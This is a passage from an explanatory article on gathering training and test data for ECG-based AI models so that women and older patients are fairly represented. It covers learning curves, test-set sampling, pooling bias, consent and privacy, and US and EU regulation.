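If women are half of future patients but their records cost four times as much as men's, the developer should collect about 40% as many records from women as from men. If women over 80 are 5% of future patients and their records cost the same as anyone else's, they should make up about 12% of the training data. So even a developer who cares only about average error should include more of a small group than its share of future patients, and one who wants to help the worst-off group would add even more.

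Real curves differ between groups, so the developer has to measure them. One way is to train versions of the model on all the men and random subsets of the women, then test every version on the same women. The error values below are invented.

| Women in the training set | Women's error | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 16.32% | |
| 500 | 14.47% | 1.85 points |
| 1,000 | 13.16% | 1.31 points |

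The second gain is 0.71 times the first. If that pattern continues, doubling the number of women to 2,000 would add another 0.93 points, and that doubling and all later ones would together add 0.93 / (1 − 0.71) = 3.2 points. The floor would then be about 10%.

Real measurements are much noisier than this. With 200 diseased women in the test set, the margin of error on sensitivity can be larger than any gain in the table. Testing every version of the model on the same women and averaging over many random subsets removes much of that noise, but any forecast of the floor is still rough.

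Chen and colleagues used subsets in this way to forecast how gaps between groups would change with more data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that such forecasts assume new records come from the same distribution as the old ones. A curve measured on a hospital's inpatients can't predict the effect of adding women from a screening clinic.

### When more records won't help

A flat curve means that more records of the same kind will change little. If the curve is flat because the ECG doesn't show the disease, the money should go to another measurement.

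To find out which patients need an additional measurement, Chen and colleagues suggest clustering patients with similar records and looking for clusters where the error differs most between demographic groups. If outcomes vary within a cluster for reasons the recorded data can't explain, another test might help explain them. For women with a suspected heart attack and a normal first ECG, that test could be a second ECG an hour later.

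Wrong labels are harder to spot, because the curve can fall even while the model learns to repeat doctors' mistakes. A developer can check for them by scanning a random sample of women labelled healthy. If 15 of 500 have the disease, the true share among all women labelled healthy is probably between 2% and 5%. If only 6% of women have a diagnosis, that would be a serious problem, and correcting old labels would be a better use of money than buying new records with the same fault.

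### The scarce cell

A target of "more women" is usually too vague. At the rates in Ozek and colleagues' test data, finding one woman with a low ejection fraction takes about 16 echocardiograms, and finding one man takes about nine. Scanning a thousand more women would add only about 61 cases. The same number of scans in the general population would find even fewer, because doctors had already chosen the patients in the test data for a scan.

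Searching hospital records for women with a diagnosis is far cheaper than enrolling patients as they arrive, but it finds only the women whose disease a doctor recognized. To find missed heart attacks as well, for example, a study would have to enrol everyone who comes to an emergency department with possible symptoms, including breathlessness or nausea without chest pain. Each patient would need repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. X-ray images of the arteries would not be enough to confirm the diagnosis, because some women have heart attacks without any significant narrowing.

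Healthy people over 80 are hard to find in hospitals, so a study could invite them from a population register or general practitioners' lists and give each an ECG and an echocardiogram. It would also need to offer home visits or transport to avoid recruiting mostly the fittest.

Developers also need to define "healthy" carefully. A model for low ejection fraction needs training data from older people without that condition, but these people may have other illnesses, as did many of the patients whom Ozek and colleagues' model wrongly flagged. Adding data from very fit 85-year-olds might do little to improve the model's accuracy for such patients, whom hospitals already have in large numbers. Developers should therefore check which older patients the model misclassifies before deciding whom to recruit.

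Scanning everyone is expensive when most people are healthy, but a test set doesn't require it. Suppose a model screens 5,000 women over 65 and flags 1,000 of them. The study scans all 1,000 and finds 120 with the disease. It also scans a random 400 of the 4,000 women whom the model cleared and finds four. Each of those four represents ten women, so the model missed about 40, and its sensitivity is

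120 / (120 + 40) = 75%.

This takes 1,400 scans instead of 5,000, but it gives a less precise estimate of sensitivity. Finding four cases among 400 cleared women is compatible with anywhere from 11 to 102 missed women in total, which puts sensitivity between 54% and 92%. Scanning more of the cleared women would narrow that range.

### Collecting for training and collecting for testing

Suppose a developer finds 200 more women over 75 with a low ejection fraction. Adding them to a training set that already has 5,000 such women would cut the error by only 0.03 percentage points on the 1/√n curve. Adding them to the test set of Ozek and colleagues, which probably has about 42 such women, would shrink the margin of error on a sensitivity of 81% from about 12 percentage points to 5.

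New test data can be worth collecting even when the learning curve is flat. They can show, for example, that the model misses a third of older women with the disease, and a hospital could then lower the threshold for older women or send them straight for a scan. A few hundred local patients are far too few to train a network, but they can be enough to recalibrate its scores for a group. The recalibrated model then has to be tested on different patients.

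Training and testing also need different patients. For training, a developer can collect as many rare cases as possible and correct for their prevalence afterwards. A test set should resemble the patients the model will be used on, or include weights that correct for the difference. Its labels also need to be more reliable than those in the training set.

Test patients also have to be new to the model, which is a problem with the best-known public collections because many developers have trained on them. In their review, Lawal and colleagues plan to treat repeated use of the same ECG datasets as a possible source of bias, and to group studies that share a dataset so that they aren't counted as independent confirmation.

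### Archives and pooled hospitals

Large archives are the cheapest source of new records. The Danish cohort has millions of patients, and *Open Science to Foster Progress in Automatic ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, 2024) points to a Harvard and Emory database of more than ten million ECGs. That database has no expert annotations, so it suits pretraining better than the final stage of training. The bottleneck is what Strodthoff calls clinical ground truth, a diagnosis that comes from something other than the ECG. For many developers, collecting data from older women may therefore mean finding or paying for echocardiograms to match existing ECGs.

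An ECG archive has no records from people who never had an ECG. Combining data from several hospitals widens the range of patients, but it can also make patients' sex or age correlate with the hospital they came from. In a hypothetical case, a general hospital has few records from women, so a developer adds records from a women's heart clinic.

| Source | Men | Men with disease | Women | Women with disease |
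|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) |
| Women's heart clinic | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 2,400 (40%) |
| Pooled | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 8,000 | 2,600 (32.5%) |

The pooled data contain equal numbers of women and men, but disease is now three times as common among the women as among the men. A network can lower its loss by giving all women higher scores, which would cause unnecessary scans at the general hospital. It could also learn to recognize the clinic's ECG machines. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, lists recording equipment and referral patterns among the sources of bias in ECG data.

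Testing on the pooled data has the same problem. If the model did worse for women, the cause could be their sex or the clinic, and comparing their results with the men's couldn't separate the two because the clinic has no men. The solution is to collect data from women and men, with and without the disease, at each hospital, and to test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data.

Hospitals also label ECGs differently. Strodthoff warns that the same diagnostic term can refer to different conditions when datasets don't specify their criteria, such as the length of an interval. Suppose one hospital calls a PR interval long above 200 ms and another above 220 ms. If most of the older women in the data come from the first hospital, the network will learn a lower limit for them for no medical reason. Pooling data from different hospitals is worthwhile only if someone first reconciles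 the definitions.

### Recruitment and record linkage

Active recruitment can reach people who are missing from archives. Feeney and colleagues recommend it for the smallest racial groups, because a larger random sample of a hospital's patients would add few of them. Such a sample would also add few healthy people over 90. Almost any large archive, however, has plenty of women overall.

Recruitment is slow, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, argue that mistrust keeps people from communities already underrepresented in heart data from taking part. They cite FAITH!, a heart health programme that researchers in Minnesota designed with Black churches, as having raised participation in research. The example is encouraging, but it concerns race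 and a health app, so it doesn't show how to recruit older women for an ECG study.

Linking demographic records to an existing dataset can make it usable for an audit, though it adds no patients. Feeney and colleagues had an ethics board's approval to do this for TMED-2. They also rechecked patients whose race an earlier publication had given as "Other" and found that most were Asian or had no recorded race. In MIMIC-IV-ECHO, a patient's recorded race sometimes changed between hospital admissions, so the team used the most frequent entry.

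This work needs no new scans and should usually come first, because a developer can't tell which patients are underrepresented without knowing who is already in the data. Its accuracy depends on the hospital's records, though. For example, the documentation for MIMIC describes its sex field as "genotypical sex" but doesn't mention any genetic testing.

### Consent, privacy and cost

Researchers can often use archived ECGs without asking each patient, provided an ethics board approves. This keeps costs low and includes patients who would not reply to a letter asking for consent, but patients may object to uses they never agreed to. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a survey of racial and ethnic minority patients in which 64% were comfortable with developers using their medical data to train AI tools. If the other 36% opted out, the groups with the fewest records would have even fewer.

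Requiring individual consent also leaves gaps in the data. People with dementia may be unable to give it, and someone having a heart attack is too ill to read a form. Both problems affect older patients more. Researchers can ask a relative, or ask the patient afterwards where the law allows it, but either option takes extra staff time.

Strodthoff notes that ECGs are relatively easy to pseudonymize, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. This protects a 60-year-old man in a large archive better than a 97-year-old woman with a rare diagnosis at a small hospital, because her remaining details make her easier to identify. The records that fairness researchers most want to add are therefore the hardest to publish safely. Keeping records on a secure server, like the one that holds the Danish data, reduces the risk that patients will be identified.

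The main expense is usually the confirming test, such as an echocardiogram. A hospital can export thousands of stored ECGs for little more than the cost of one programmer's time, but each echocardiogram needs a trained operator and someone to interpret the images. This expense is another reason to measure the learning curve before collecting more data.

### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist for papers about prediction models. According to Feeney and colleagues, researchers who follow it should describe known health inequalities, give the number of patients in key demographic groups and report the model's performance in those groups (item 23a). They found no earlier results by subgroup for any of the six echocardiogram datasets they examined. They also note that TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension for large language models, leaves out these items.

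In December 2024, an international group published the STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Dataset makers should state which groups are present, which are missing and why, and how they recorded traits such as sex and ethnicity. Users should identify the groups at risk of harm and check how well a model performs for them.

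Both documents are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. Neither sets a minimum number of women or older patients, so a paper could comply by reporting a result for nine women over 80.

### US rules

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft of its main guidance on AI devices. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the patients in their training and test data and report performance by subgroup. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of how a model works and how well it performs.

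The guidance is still a draft. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to finish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it could appear by autumn 2027. The final version will still be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

A second FDA document, already final, makes it easier to use newly collected data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that a manufacturer describes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes to its model without a new application for each one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For example, a developer could plan to retrain an ECG model once it had records from 5,000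 more women over 80, and specify the tests the new version must pass.

Few companies have used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 devices authorized in 2024 and found a plan for 28 of them (16.7%).

### EU rules

In the European Union, most ECG software that helps doctors diagnose disease should count as high-risk under the AI Act, because an outside body has to assess it before sale. *Article 10* of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to manage their data properly, including its collection and origin. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people doctors will use the software on. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health and take steps to correct them. Like the US guidance, the Article sets no numerical target.

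These duties are not due to apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

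The July regulation made three other changes that matter here:

- The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and can limit the AI Act's requirements there. Medical devices are among the products it can consider, so Article 10 may end up applying to them only in part.
- A model already on sale when the rules take effect can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If retraining on more women counts as a significant change, a company could avoid the new duties by leaving an unbalanced model alone.
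- Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as health records and ethnicity, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, but a heart attack diagnosis is.

This permission doesn't allow researchers to pass data to others, so they can't use it to build a shared test set of older women from several hospitals. That requires another legal basis, such as consent.

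### What manufacturers disclose

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices. Public summaries gave the patients' sex for 73 of them (43.5%) and race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%). Earlier reporting seems to have been worse. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 in which 77.9% of summaries had no demographic data and 3.6% gave race or ethnicity. The two studies may have counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

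Both counts include products other than ECG products, and both are based on public summaries. A company may have given the FDA more detail than the public can see, as Pathwai may have done with EchoNext's results by age and sex.

Knowing how many women were in a test set also doesn't show how well the model worked for them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies that tested radiology products. It found that 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex, or race or ethnicity, but only 83 reported performance for any of these groups. Six of those 83 left out the group's size, so a reader could judge both the result and its precision in 77 studies, or 14%.
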